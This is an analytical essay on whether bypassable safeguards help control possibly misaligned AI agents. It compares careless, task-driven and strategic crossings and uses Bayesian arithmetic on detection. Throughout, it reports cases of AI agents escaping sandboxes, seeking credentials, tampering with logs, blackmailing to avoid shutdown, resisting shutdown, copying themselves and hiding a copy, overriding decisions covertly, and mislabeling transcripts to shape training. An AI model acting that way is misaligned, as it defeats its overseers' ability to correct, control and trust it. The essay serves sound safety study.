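# The value of bypassable safeguards in controlling possibly misaligned AI systems

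## What bypassable safeguards are and why their value is disputed

A bypassable safeguard is a control that a capable AI system could get past if it tried. Examples include written rules and filters that catch most bad commands but miss a few. These safeguards matter more now because of agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. Agents run commands, edit files and send messages, often for hours with nobody watching, so one that ignores a rule can wipe a database, while a chatbot that does so only produces bad text.

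A hard barrier, by contrast, is a control meant to make an action impossible whatever the system tries. Unplugging the network cable is a hard barrier against an agent sending email, while writing "do not send email" in its instructions is a bypassable safeguard. Unplugging the cable is the stronger measure, but it also prevents any work that needs a network, so people who want useful agents keep ending up with bypassable safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that isolating its programming agent is safe, but that every new capability needs setting up and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

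### Rules, prompts, lists and logs

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's shared folders. Its owners might start with a written rule never to delete another team's files. Nothing in the computer enforces this rule, so it works only if the agent remembers it, correctly judges who owns each file, and complies. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

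A confirmation prompt makes the agent stop and ask a person before deleting anything, so its value depends largely on how carefully that person reviews the request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93 percent of requests. Most of what a coding agent asks for probably deserves approval, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people stop looking closely at what they approve. It has since replaced routine prompts on several plans with another bypassable safeguard, an automatic filter (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

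A blocklist is a list of forbidden commands, file types or addresses. Software refuses anything that matches an entry and lets everything else through. Anthropic, whose own filter strips out a list of risky permissions, concedes that any such list will be incomplete. People have also long worked around blocklists. SecureWorld's *AI Agents Don't Have to Follow Directions* recalls employees who needed legitimate attachments for work that the company's email filter rejected. They meant no harm, but they arranged with the senders to get the files past the filter.

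The last example is a log that someone reviews later, such as a record of file deletions that an administrator reads each week. The log doesn't directly prevent anything, and an agent can bypass it by keeping an act out of the record or making the act look ordinary. It still counts as a safeguard because an owner who learns of a deletion afterward can restore the files and change the agent's permissions.

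Whether a control is a hard barrier depends on the AI system it has to contain. The standard example is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud, some of them without internet access. When the company's earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model that OpenAI had trained for very long tasks kept trying and got out after an hour. The sandbox that had been a hard barrier was only a bypassable safeguard for the newer model, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught the change.

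An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that the people responsible for it would reject. AI control is the set of measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the system is misaligned. People working on alignment try to give a system the right aims, while people working on control assume that this may have failed and ask what the system could then do. Bypassable safeguards look weakest from the standpoint of control, since the system may be both unwilling to comply with them and clever enough to get around them.

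### Careless, task-driven and strategic crossings

Call any act that goes past a safeguard a crossing, whatever the reason for it. The reason matters a great deal, though.

An agent can bypass a safeguard by mistake, through carelessness. In one case from Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehavior, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

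In a task-driven crossing, the agent knows about an obstacle and bypasses it to finish its assigned work. Another of Anthropic's agents hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking anyone. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior and finds it tricky to catch because the agent shows no hostile reasoning, and its actions look like ordinary problem-solving that continues past the point where the user would have stopped it.

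A strategic crossing serves an aim that the system hides. Anthropic wrote, when it described its filter, that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests each new one for this. (Its list of threats also includes prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent. There the opponent is a person outside.)

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, draws the line differently, by what the system knows. A system that causes harm unknowingly has made a mistake, while one that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent is misaligned. By that definition, many cases in which an agent bypasses a safeguard only to finish its task count as misalignment. This seems right, but it groups overeager coding agents with scheming ones, and a safeguard may work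 well on one kind and badly on the other.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, agents escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of this to agents trying to cheat on a test they could not otherwise pass, which makes the crossings task-driven. But in an outside investigation, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes those attempts as part of an effort to make the scorer accept the cheating. An agent can start with an ordinary task and end up concealing things without ever having a secret long-term aim.

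The value of a weak safeguard differs across the three cases because the AI resists it to different degrees. An AI that crosses a line carelessly isn't trying to get past the safeguard, so a reminder or a pause may be enough. An agent bent on finishing a task does try, sometimes for hours, but it often doesn't hide this. One of OpenAI's models wrote openly, to the user and in its own reasoning, that it was getting around a security scanner. A strategic system would choose its moment and avoid whatever controls it knew about, so a reminder or a pause would not stop it.

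The evidence so far on how common each kind is comes mostly from agents with ordinary motives. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks and deliberately left the unauthorized action technically possible in each one, so that little besides the user's instruction stood in the way. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. In matched comparisons, they overstepped more often under the everyday pressures of a job (23.5 percent) than under malicious planted instructions (17.6 percent). More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. These rates don't predict how often agents would overstep in normal office work, because the researchers built the tasks around documented ways of going wrong. They do show that an agent can exceed its authority without an attacker or a hidden aim.

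Users' complaints show a similar pattern. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of reported failures, counts 498 reports (7.5 percent) of agents going beyond the task and 276 (4.2 percent) of agents taking a consequential step without asking, but only 88 (1.3 percent) of agents bypassing or disabling a safety or security control. However, users report only what they notice, so the count would leave out cases where an agent strategically crossed a boundary without being noticed.

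Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, such as fixing code, tidying folders, chasing invoices and writing to customers. Suppose also that, without safeguards, 1,000 of those tasks would include a careless crossing and 200 a task-driven one. Nobody can reliably estimate the number of strategic crossings. There may be none in a given year, or there may be one, which could do more harm than all the other crossings combined. If the company adds a rule and a filter that stop nine in ten careless crossings, it will have 900 fewer accidents a year, but it may have done nothing to prevent a strategic crossing.

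### The two positions

Skeptics argue that a safeguard that fails against a capable opponent mainly reassures its owner. This view comes from computer security, where the opponent is a person who can keep trying. Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that the 95 percent of attacks on agents that some products promise to catch is "a failing grade" by web security standards. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) similarly describes the guardrails on many AI systems as "more like suggestions than barriers". Both sources are discussing people who defeat the controls, but the argument also applies to a misaligned AI if it searches for gaps as patiently as a human attacker would.

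If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker who can retry without penalty has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and about a 99 percent chance within 90. Real attempts aren't independent, and a capable attacker who learns from each failure will usually do better. Skeptics add that feeling protected can do harm if it leads the owner to give the agent more access.

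The opposing view is that a bypassable safeguard removes accidents and makes deliberate attempts visible. On accidents, defenders can cite Anthropic's filter, which missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions in tests. Anthropic says the filter's value depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement for a user who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backward for one who reads every request with care. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during that kind of test more than a hundredfold. Instructions are among the easiest safeguards to bypass, but the comparison also changed the software, so the reduction can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Even a hundredth of a high rate is still too much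 when over a thousand agents are running.

*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a 2024 Redwood Research essay by Buck Shlegeris, makes the point about visibility most clearly. It considers hostile employees who might well defeat a company's security on their hundredth attempt. If the company catches and fires them during their first, they never get the chance to find and exploit the weakness.

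Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, leans toward this side. His January 2025 essay on Windows on Theory, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, argues that "Detection is more important than prevention", and he borrows a colleague's remark that burglars stay away because of the alarm, not the lock. An attacker has to get past refusals only once but has to escape detection every time. A company can also make its detection more sensitive, because false alarms take time to investigate but don't make the product worse. Barak still calls prevention essential, and his cases are mostly of people misusing a model. Someone using a model to build a weapon has to ask many questions, but a misaligned agent with the right access might need only one command, and detection would then come too late to prevent the damage.

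Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) relies more heavily on imperfect measures. It proposes auditing a model for signs of misalignment at several points in training, rewinding and retraining when a sign appears, and continuing to monitor the model after release. It acknowledges that no single method is reliable, but argues that half a dozen largely independent checks would be very hard to evade all at once. It claims this only for systems at about the level of human experts, and predicts that the approach will start to fail for systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

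DeepMind's plan is harder to place, because skeptics and defenders of bypassable safeguards could each support parts of it. Shah and colleagues would train the model to be aligned but still treat it as an untrusted insider. Some of their measures, such as access control and sandboxing, are meant to be hard barriers. Others, such as logging, auditing and detecting unusual behavior, only make it more likely that somebody notices a problem. Shah and colleagues say much less about mistakes, because they think mistakes are less likely to cause severe harm and can be handled with standard safety engineering.

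Much of the dispute depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Willison's attacker faces none, while Shlegeris's employee gets fired. An agent could be in either position, and its owner has some control over which. If a blocked command at the 100,000-task company only returns an error message, the agent can keep trying. Anthropic's filter, by contrast, stops the agent and calls in a person after three blocked actions in a row, or after twenty in one session. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, an agent that did nothing but try would have about a 14 percent chance of getting through under the limit of three, and about a 64 percent chance if only the limit of twenty applied.

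## Stopping accidents and careless shortcuts

An agent that is about to delete the wrong file by mistake doesn't keep trying to get past a barrier, so even a weak one can often stop it.

### How a weak barrier filters

An agent tidying a company's shared folders makes some mistakes because it doesn't know what is off limits. A folder called "old exports" looks like clutter, and nothing in the name shows that the finance team has to keep it until an audit in March. With one line in its instructions explaining this, an agent that only wants to tidy up has no reason to touch the folder.

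Good instructions don't prevent other mistakes, in which the agent knows the rule but misapplies it. The agent that tried to delete a job with a similar name on Anthropic's cluster may well have known that it should cancel only the user's own jobs. Pausing before the deletion to show the job owner's name would have given the agent or the user a chance to notice the mismatch. The name matters more than the pause, because an "Are you sure?" prompt alone gives them no new information.

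A barrier can also make the permitted route easier than the forbidden one. If permanent deletion requires a written reason and a second command, while moving a file to a recoverable archive takes one command, an agent that just wants the folder empty will mostly use the archive. This helps most when an agent would bypass a barrier only to finish its task. The agent that went looking for other credentials after a login error had no obvious legitimate way to finish its task, and a simple way to request access would have provided one. Without such an option, an agent has to either fail the task or bypass the barrier, and it may choose to bypass it because developers train agents to finish tasks.

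None of this does much against strategic crossings, so how well a weak barrier performs depends on the mix it meets:

**share of crossings stopped = sum over kinds of (share of that kind × fraction of that kind stopped)**

Suppose that, without a safeguard, a group of agents would produce 1,000 crossings a year, of which 800 would be careless, 190 task-driven and 10 strategic. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The owners add a rule that stops 90 percent of the careless crossings, 60 percent of the task-driven ones and none of the strategic ones. The rule stops about 83 percent of all crossings (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0).

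Now suppose that each careless or task-driven crossing does one unit of damage and each strategic crossing does 1,000.

| Kind | Crossings without the rule | Stopped | Remaining | Damage without the rule | Damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 800 | 720 | 80 | 800 | 80 |
| Task-driven | 190 | 114 | 76 | 190 | 76 |
| Strategic | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 834 | 166 | 10,990 | 10,156 |

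The rule stops five out of six crossings but prevents only 834 of the 10,990 units of damage, which is under 8 percent.

That result depends on how much more damage a strategic crossing does than an ordinary one, which nobody knows. If it did only ten times the damage, the same rule would prevent about 77 percent of the harm, and at around 68 times it would still prevent half. With no strategic crossings at all, the rule would prevent 84 percent. Someone who mostly worries about wiped folders can therefore reasonably value this rule much more than someone who mostly worries about catastrophe.

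The 83 percent also depends on the mix of crossings. If 500 were careless, 400 task-driven and 100 strategic, the same rule would stop only 69 percent. A buyer can't learn much from a vendor's advertised overall block rate without knowing what mix the vendor tested.

The filter also raises the share of crossings that are strategic, from 1 percent of the original thousand to 6 percent of the 166 that remain. Each remaining crossing therefore deserves a closer look than it would have before.

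### Stating the limits in the prompt

The simplest way to tell an agent about a limit is to write it into the prompt. The wording matters, as three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 show. In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. An outside organization's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake, but the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

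Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) puts part of the blame on the models. They were reckless in pursuit of a narrow goal. They also started from the belief that everything was a simulation, and may have interpreted later signs of the real internet to fit that belief. Anthropic calls these findings preliminary. It also faults the setup. A model told that it has no internet access has some reason to think that anything it can reach must be fake, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

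Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to state the scope in every prompt, including the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. It wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

While the sandbox holds, telling an agent that it has no network connection seems nearly interchangeable with telling it not to use one. If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the claim becomes false, and the agent has to work out what a working connection means. The connection might be part of the simulation, or the testers might have changed their minds. The instruction stays valid whether or not the connection works, so it can still do some good after the hard barrier has failed, and the agent doesn't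 need to solve that puzzle to know what to do.

A rule such as "You should not access the internet" also suggests that internet access may be possible, and a strategic system could use that information. The risk seems worth taking if the agent would discover the connection anyway during its work. It seems less worthwhile for a secret the agent would otherwise never come across, such as the location of a password file. In that case, the owner may do better to move the file than to write a rule about it.

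In the same guidance, Anthropic asks testers to confirm in advance that each challenge has a solution. It says agents often look for other ways to complete a task when a target is offline or the task can't be done, which makes them more likely to stray out of scope. An impossible task, like a missing permitted route, gives the agent a strong reason to break the scope rules, however well they are written.

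Anthropic based this advice on incidents, not on a controlled comparison of the two wordings. The best support for stating limits at all comes from the company's later tests, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that models reached past deliberately weak limits 68 to 96 percent less often when they were told the limits and told to stop and report if they lacked permission. Rates from such tests don't carry over directly to ordinary use.

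### When models disregard explicit instructions

Explicit instructions work less well when a model has its own reason to disobey them. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several companies in simulated workplaces and gave them access to sensitive information. In some scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that the models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions not to act harmfully, and that they behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. Anthropic had not seen such behavior in real deployments at the time.

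Those results describe older models. Anthropic has since reported that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of agentic misalignment in its tests to zero. The 2025 experiments still matter here because the disobedient models already had an order that covered the case, so stating it more clearly would probably have achieved little.

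Clearer wording can still help a great deal when the original rule leaves room for a convenient reading. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports a controlled test of this in which models judged other models' behavior. Each judge read a transcript in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some transcripts involved an experiment meant to cause distress in AI systems, and others involved work that supported surveillance of citizens. The judge had to say whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. But the judge's prompt also stated that developers would use transcripts labeled noncompliant to train this kind of refusal out of future models.

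Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled 85.6 percent of 90 trials under a loose grading rule, which covered only whether the model being graded had followed its operator's instructions. Some judges argued that a model that refuses for good reasons is complying with a higher instruction. Lynch and colleagues then tightened the rule so that refusing, delaying or questioning counted as noncompliance even when the reasons were ethical, and Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7 percent.

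Clear rules reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels, but mostly without replacing them with right ones. The model now gave no usable label in 75.6 percent of trials, usually because it declined to take part, and it answered correctly in only about 18 percent. With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8's wrong labels fell from 74.4 to 6.7 percent, and it answered correctly in 92.2 percent of trials. Both models would satisfy an owner who wants honest records, since an open refusal misleads nobody, but only Opus 4.8 would satisfy an owner who needs the work done.

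Lynch and colleagues also tested making the permitted route easier by restoring the loose rule and adding an official option to decline. Mythos Preview's wrong labels dropped to 4.4 percent, about the same improvement as the tighter wording had produced. The option helped other models less. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7 percent. Confusion does not easily explain the remaining wrong labels. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that developers would train against compliance instead, wrong labels from Claude judges fell to 3.3 percent or less. The judges could evidently read the transcripts and were choosing labels for their effects.

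Other scenarios in the study gave models more freedom to act. In one, a research agent had objected to an experiment at a fictional AI project, and the project lead had replied that the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Across all twelve models, the agent overrode the decision openly in 88 of 240 runs and secretly in 12, including those 11. The open overrides don't fit neatly among careless, task-driven and strategic crossings, because the agent has an aim of its own but doesn't hide it. The filtering formula can include them as a fourth kind, with its own fraction stopped.

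In a separate scenario, leadership told an agent to drop a safety concern, and only 9 of 260 runs included an attempt to send confidential information outside the company. These results don't show that orders work better against leaks than against sabotage, because the researchers didn't run either scenario without the order and had deliberately searched for situations that produce failures. Another run is more direct evidence of a written rule failing. Gemini's instructions told it to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down, but it copied itself to a public site when the operator did so. When the operator asked it to remove the copy, it took down the visible one and secretly kept another.

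### What car thieves did

Unlike these tests, car theft has years of records of real offenders facing a real barrier. It's also a harder test of the filter than careless agents would be, because every car thief intends to steal.

An electronic immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, which prevents hot-wiring. A determined thief can still steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. The European Union made the device mandatory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Because the requirement depended on a car's build date, not its risk of theft, researchers could treat it as a natural experiment, with older cars as the comparison group.

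*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) follows 24 car models through Dutch theft records from 1995 to 2008. Each of its 3,597 observations is the theft rate for one model, at one age, in one calendar year. The study compares cars with and without an immobilizer, controlling for model, age, calendar year and year of manufacture. It can separate the effect of the immobilizer from that of the year of manufacture because immobilizers became standard in different models at different times, between 1995 and 1998.

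A working paper estimates that the theft rate of cars with engine immobilisers was 72 percent below that of cars without them. Part of the gap arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose by an estimated 26 percent, leaving a net reduction of 46 percent. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40 percent. The lower figure is probably better, because the working paper models the logarithm of the theft rate but reports the coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates large falls. Converted properly, the coefficients imply a gap of 51 percent, a rise of 30 percent for older cars and a net fall of 37 percent.

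The effect varied by type of car. With the same conversion, the device cut thefts by about half in the two cheapest classes, but by only about 15 percent for executive cars, which the data can't distinguish from no effect. Van Ours and Vollaard had expected this difference because of what police investigators told them. Joyriders and people who need a way home after a night out take cheap cars off the street, while professionals steal expensive cars to sell. The person who wants to get home is a fair comparison for an agent that bypasses a safeguard to complete its task, since both act deliberately but don't particularly care about using the forbidden route.

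*Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation* covers 16 studies from the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and the United States, 15 of which also found that immobilizers reduced theft. The reductions were mostly larger for temporary thefts, in which the owner gets the car back, than for permanent ones. A count of prevented thefts probably overstates the immobilizer's benefit, because it most often stopped the thefts that cost owners less. The invented rule that stopped 83 percent of crossings had the same problem to a greater degree.

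Car thieves are an imperfect guide to AI agents, which may get past a barrier much sooner. The immobilizer was close to impossible to overcome in its first years, and thieves took about ten years to find a way of disabling it, whereas OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox in an hour. The Dutch results show only what a barrier can do while most of the people who encounter it can't easily beat it.

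Physical crime prevention seems to prevent more crime than it displaces, though critics have long argued that crime just moves to the next street or the next car. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime (with locks, lighting or cameras, for example) instead of the offender. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. The review's 2017 reprint reports displacement in 26 percent of them, and in 27 percent crime also fell in places or for targets that the measure didn't cover. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime prevented, and when crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller.

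The 26 percent is a share of observations, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence consistent with displacement, but many of the evaluations had designs too weak to show whether crime had moved. The center recommends treating the numbers as a general guide. They are enough to reject the claim that blocked crime always moves, but they can't be used to predict how much will move in a new setting.

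AI agents probably switch methods when blocked more often than thieves do. A thief who knows only how to hot-wire a car has to learn a new method, find tools and accept new risks. An agent that meets a blocked command can try a different one within seconds and with little effort, and often will if its task is still unfinished. This switching lowers the fraction stopped in the filtering formula. In the invented case, the rule blocked 114 of 190 task-driven crossings. If the agents completed a third of those by another route, the true number stopped would be 76, or 40 percent instead of 60, and the overall share would fall from 83 to about 80 percent. The overall share falls only slightly because most crossings are careless, and an agent that stopped because it learned of its mistake has no reason to look for another route. An owner who wants the true figure for task-driven crossings has to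 count the tasks in which the agent got past the limit by any route, because counting blocked commands would give 114 stopped instead of 76.

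## What an attempted bypass reveals

A count of blocked commands overstates how many crossings a rule prevents, but each one is evidence about the agent that issued it. How strong that evidence is depends largely on how clear the limit was.

Suppose an agent tidying a company's shared folders deletes one called "old exports". If nobody told it that the finance team needs the folder until March, the deletion reveals almost nothing about its aims, because any well-meaning agent might have done the same. If its instructions named the folder and forbade deleting it, ignorance is a much less likely explanation. The agent may still have lost track of the instruction during a long run, or decided that a tidy drive mattered more. But because fewer innocent explanations remain, the worrying ones become more likely.

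The models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had an excuse for going online, because their instructions wrongly told them they had no internet access. They would have had less of an excuse if the instructions had plainly ordered them to stay offline.

### How far a crossing should change an owner's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

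**P(misaligned | crossing) = P(crossing | misaligned) × P(misaligned) ÷ P(crossing)**

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a system is misaligned given that it has crossed a limit. P(crossing) is the overall probability that a system crosses a limit, whether or not it is misaligned.

Take an invented case in which 1 percent of AI systems are seriously misaligned, meaning here that they have a hidden aim for which they would do serious harm. During a trial period, 20 percent of these systems cross a certain limit. So do 2 percent of the others, which are careless or too eager to finish a task. The probability that a system that crosses is seriously misaligned is then

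(0.20 × 0.01) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0020 ÷ 0.0218 ≈ 9 percent.

If a system bypasses the safeguard, its owner should be about nine times as worried as before that it has a hidden aim, though ten in eleven of the systems that do this have none.

Now suppose the owner states the limit as a clear rule, and only 0.1 percent of the other systems cross it. The same calculation gives 0.0020 ÷ 0.00299, or about 67 percent. The misaligned systems' behavior has not changed, so crossing is stronger evidence only because the other systems have mostly stopped doing it.

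The figures are easier to follow as counts. Of 100,000 systems, 1,000 would be seriously misaligned:

| | Vague limit | Clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that cross | 200 | 200 |
| Other systems that cross | 1,980 | 99 |
| Misaligned share of those that cross | 9% | 67% |
| Misaligned systems that don't cross | 800 | 800 |
| Other systems that don't cross | 97,020 | 98,901 |
| Misaligned share of those that don't cross | 0.8% | 0.8% |

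Staying within the limit is much weaker evidence of alignment than crossing it is of misalignment. Under the clear rule, a system that doesn't cross has about a 0.8 percent chance of being seriously misaligned, down from 1 percent, because four in five of the misaligned systems don't cross either. Waiting longer may not help. If every misaligned system had an independent 20 percent chance of crossing in each trial period, ten periods without a crossing would lower the probability to about 0.1 percent. But if the same 20 percent always cross and the rest never do, perhaps because they hold back on purpose, the probability stays near 0.8 percent however long the owner waits.

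How much a crossing reveals depends on how many times more often misaligned systems cross than other systems do. They cross ten times as often under the vague limit and 200 times as often under the clear rule. A rule that also restrained misaligned systems could make crossings much rarer without making each one more informative than under the vague limit. If the misaligned systems' rate fell from 20 percent to 1 percent while the others' fell to 0.1 percent, misaligned systems would again cross ten times as often, and a crossing would again mean a 9 percent chance that the system was misaligned.

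The starting probability matters too, and people disagree about it by orders of magnitude. If a system breaks the clear rule, somebody who thought that one system in 10,000 was seriously misaligned should move only to about 2 percent, while somebody who started at 10 percent should move to about 96 percent. Both can reason correctly from the same incident and still disagree about whether to switch the system off.

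### When clearer instructions remove the behavior

Shutdown experiments show how much a clearer instruction can change the meaning of an act. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of math problems and was told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

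The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. If harmless models resist nine times in ten, resistance is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Even if a seriously misaligned model always resisted, by Bayes' rule, seeing a model resist would raise the probability that it is seriously misaligned from 1 percent to only about 1.1 percent.

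The researchers then used the user's prompt to tell the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. After such an instruction, resistance from o3 would be unusual enough to investigate. A single case from Grok 4 would still provide little new information, although its overall rate shows that it can't be relied on to follow a plain order. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the researchers explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

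Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the written reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same setup to find out why it resisted shutdown. It concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and reports that the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after learning that, so this is good evidence against a survival motive in these models.

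Thorstad concludes that the shutdown results are weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. The experiments covered one kind of task, in which nothing harmful would have happened if the model had kept running, and most of the remaining failures to shut down came from one of the thirteen models. His conclusion seems right for the high rates of resistance under ambiguous instructions. But the 2 percent that remained in Grok 4 under the strongest wording deserves more attention than the earlier 95 percent, because that wording had removed most of the innocent explanations. However, DeepMind's further clarifications removed the resistance in the models it tested, which suggests that some apparent defiance of a clear rule is confusion that the rule's author hasn't noticed.

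An owner also can't tell how clear a rule is from its wording alone. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's prompt. Before treating a crossing as evidence, the owner has to test how often well-behaved systems cross the rule with that wording and in that location, because the 0.1 percent in the calculation is otherwise a guess.

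### Rare events and false alarms

The 67 percent also depends on the trial having a fixed length. Suppose a harmless system has a 0.1 percent chance of crossing on every task. After 1,000 tasks, which an agent working around the clock reaches quickly, about 63 percent of harmless systems will have crossed at least once. An owner who checks only whether a system has ever crossed will then learn almost nothing from finding that it has.

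Computer security faced this problem decades ago with intrusion detection software, which scans a network's activity records and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million activity records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million, or 0.002 percent, belong to an intrusion.

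Give this site a perfect detector, which never misses an intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. Bayes' rule gives

0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 67 percent,

so a third of the alarms are still false. If the detector catches 70 percent of intrusions, which Axelsson considers more realistic, the share of true alarms falls only to 58 percent. The false alarm rate matters far more. If it rises to one in 1,000, then even with perfect detection only about 2 percent of alarms are real.

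People often neglect how rare the event was to begin with, which is called the base-rate fallacy. In Axelsson's simplest example, a medical test is 99 percent accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

People also respond differently to an unreliable alarm. Based on research on operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson expected most people to lose faith in a detector if half of its alarms were false, and to stop caring about them if only 2 percent were true. A patient intruder can take advantage of this. Axelsson recalls old security lore that the best time to tackle an alarm system is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

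The absence of an alarm is as uninformative as silence in the earlier calculation. A record that triggers no alarm at Axelsson's site is almost certainly harmless, but 99.998 percent of all records there are harmless, so this would be true even if the detector caught nothing.

At the company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, 1,000 crossings are careless, 200 are task-driven and perhaps one is strategic. If every crossing raises an alarm, reviewers get more than three a day, and only one of the 1,201 alarms involves a hidden aim. If a clear rule stops the agents from attempting 90 percent of the careless crossings and 60 percent of the task-driven ones, 181 alarms remain, or about one every two days. Each alarm is then more than six times as likely to be the strategic one, but the chance is still only about 0.6 percent.

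This is far from 67 percent, mainly because strategic crossings are so rare in the example. It still helps in practice, because a person can carefully review one case every two days. The benefit comes from the agents following the rule. A filter that silently blocked the same commands would prevent as many accidents, but the agents would keep attempting them and reviewers would still get 1,201 alarms.

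Axelsson assumed one human security officer with other duties, but a company today could have an AI model read every alarm. This would avoid the problem of human boredom, but deliberate crossings would still be rare. If the model misclassified 1 percent of the harmless crossings among the original 1,200 as deliberate, it would make twelve false accusations a year and at most one correct one.

### Optimistic security and breaking the glass

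Innocent bypasses are the main source of false alarms, and many happen because a safeguard blocks legitimate work. One remedy is to provide an official way past the safeguard. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) proposed "optimistic security", in which a computer system assumes unusual requests are legitimate, grants them, records them, and lets an administrator undo them later if necessary.

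Zurko reports in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)* that Povey opened a workshop talk the same year with a story about a hospital on a stormy night. The only bridge is down, and the night staff need information they aren't normally allowed to see. The security system denies them access, and the patient dies. No designer could have written a rule for that storm in advance, and the computer has no way to detect that the bridge is out.

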